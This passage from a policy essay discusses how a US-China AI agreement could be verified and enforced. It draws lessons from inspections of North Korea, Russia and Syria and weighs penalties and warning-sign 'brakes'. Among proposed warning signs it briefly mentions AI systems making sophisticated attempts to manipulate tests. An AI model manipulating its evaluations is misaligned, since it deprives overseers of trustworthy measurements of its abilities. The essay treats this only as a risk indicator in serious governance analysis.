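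Blix began with questions and a request for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a formal inspection. He made the formal request on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, about nine months after the first discrepancy. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases this finding on the refusal of access, so the board did not have to prove that North Korea was making a bomb.

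North Korea still did not let inspectors into the two sites after the finding. The IAEA reported that in March 1994 North Korea also stopped them from doing some of the agreed work at its plutonium plant. That October, an agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2022 the IAEA still could not confirm that North Korea's May 1992 declaration was correct and complete.

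### Russia's missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Starting in the late 2000s, American intelligence agencies watched Russia test a new cruise missile and concluded, by comparing several tests, that it broke the treaty. The United States raised this privately in 2013 and announced a finding in July 2014, but did not name the missile publicly until late 2017, partly to protect its sources. NATO's members did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018.

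Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 km and accused the United States of violations involving missile-defence launchers and drones. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could demand a visit. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the missile's launch container. American officials stayed away because looking at a container would not reveal how far the missile could fly.

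The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six years after it first complained to Russia about a suspected violation. By then Russia had deployed the missile in question. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build similar weapons but did not remove any of Russia's.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to examine the declaration. The team collected samples, held interviews and visited sites, and it found gaps, including traces of nerve agents where Syria had declared none. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, and many of the amendments raised new questions.

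By 2016 the OPCW was reporting that it could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The following April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then ended their mandate with a veto in the Security Council. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a mild penalty seven years after the questions began. Inspectors got much better access only after the government fell in December 2024.

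| | North Korea | Russia | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Samples, then satellite pictures | Intelligence on flight tests | Samples, visits and interviews |
| Time to a finding | Nine months from the first discrepancy | About a year from the first complaint, and several from the first tests | About two years to call the declaration unverifiable |
| Response | Report to the Security Council | American withdrawal | Loss of voting rights, in 2021 |
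| Result | No access to the two sites | The treaty ended and the missile stayed | Declared stock destroyed, but gaps remained |

All three findings seem to have been correct, but each took far longer to reach than a training run takes. Inspectors did best where they had samples to compare with a declaration. But in each case the accused had already decided to accept the consequences, and a faster procedure would not have changed that decision.

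### What governments can do about a breach

Publicity is the easiest response. It could hurt an AI company that needs customers' trust, but the three governments above endured years of it. A public accusation is also hard to withdraw, so it should probably wait for a formal finding.

A government that suspects a breach can suspend its own reports in response. This is proportionate, but it leaves each side with less information about the other just when suspicion is highest, as happened with the exchange of missile data under New START. It would be safer to withhold only test results and keep sending notices of training runs and warnings of incidents. Daley suggests enhanced inspection as one of several graduated consequences. That seems a better first penalty because it gives the wronged government more information.

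Loss of access to chips or cloud services would hurt more. Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, argues that compliance should bring market access and cooperation, while non-compliance should bring increasingly severe consequences. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose grey list works similarly. But American export controls already leave less to withhold from China. The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because officials in Beijing fear that AI safety will become another reason for blacklists. Brookings would also keep any dialogue on export controls separate from safety talks.

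That advice is sensible for the two main parties. A chip ban makes more sense against a third-country cloud company that knowingly hosted an undeclared run. If a company hid the run from its own government, that government could fine the company and share its findings with the other side, which would then have little reason to punish the whole country.

As a last resort, international law generally allows a party to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other. Under the example agreement, the injured government could stop declaring its runs, but it would gain only secrecy because the agreement sets no limits. Withdrawal rules also matter. North Korea's safeguards agreement stayed in force for three months after it gave notice of withdrawal, long enough for three 29-day runs in a row. An AI agreement could require six months' notice and require the departing party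 to answer open queries before leaving.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, would allow sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, the disruption of a forbidden AI project. Those measures are motivated by a fear of human extinction and would be far too severe a response to a failure to file a declaration.

Governments also have to believe that a penalty will follow. In the earlier example, a state gained 30 points from an unnoticed run and lost 20 if its rival caught it, so a 60% chance of detection was enough to deter it. If the state expects its rival to impose the penalty only half the time, and otherwise to drop the matter with no gain or loss to either, the expected penalty falls to 10 points and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 75%. The middle level of access in that example detected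 only 70% of secret runs, so it would no longer deter cheating. A modest penalty that a government will certainly impose may therefore work better than a severe one that it would hesitate to use.

### Shared warning signs and agreed brakes

Wagman (2026) goes further in another essay, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that the two governments need not agree about privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from losing control of its own AI systems. She says they should agree on early warning signs and how to respond to them. Her examples include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in computing power. If these signs showed a danger approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow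 or pause specified kinds of work.

She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. She accepts that verification will never be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly proposes that the two countries define in advance what kind of "genuine security threat" would lead them to slow frontier development.

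Deciding early helps because neither government yet knows whose company will trigger the brake. But adding Wagman's brakes would turn the example agreement into a conditional limit and, in some cases, a conditional pause. A company could still train whatever it declares, but only until an indicator crosses a threshold.

That would lose supporters in Washington and Beijing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). President Trump and Chinese state media have dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China has a seventh of America's computing power, and 80,000 Hours estimates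 a smaller share. On either figure, a brake triggered by unusual growth in computing power would tend to stop China, because it is the country trying to catch up.

False alarms also do much more harm when they force a company to pause, which could delay its work by months, than when they only prompt a question, which takes an afternoon to answer. Some indicators depend heavily on how they are calculated. METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress fell on both sides of twice the earlier rate, so if a pause were required at that point, the choice of calculation would decide whether the company had to stop.

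Historical evidence gives the pessimists some support. Uppsala University (2026) found that states made no new verified arms agreements in the 2000s, and concludes that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Wagman's plan assumes that shared vulnerability can be enough without trust. Brookings takes a middle position, arguing that red lines and restrictions on releasing models should come only after gradual confidence-building.

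The two governments could keep the warning indicators but leave out the automatic slowdown. If a company's indicator crossed the agreed threshold, its government would owe the other a fuller report and a meeting within, say, a week. Each government would then decide for itself whether to slow its developers. Wagman would probably consider this too weak, since each government would still fear slowing down alone. But neither would have to accept a limit in advance, and they could add a binding slowdown later if the indicators proved reliable.
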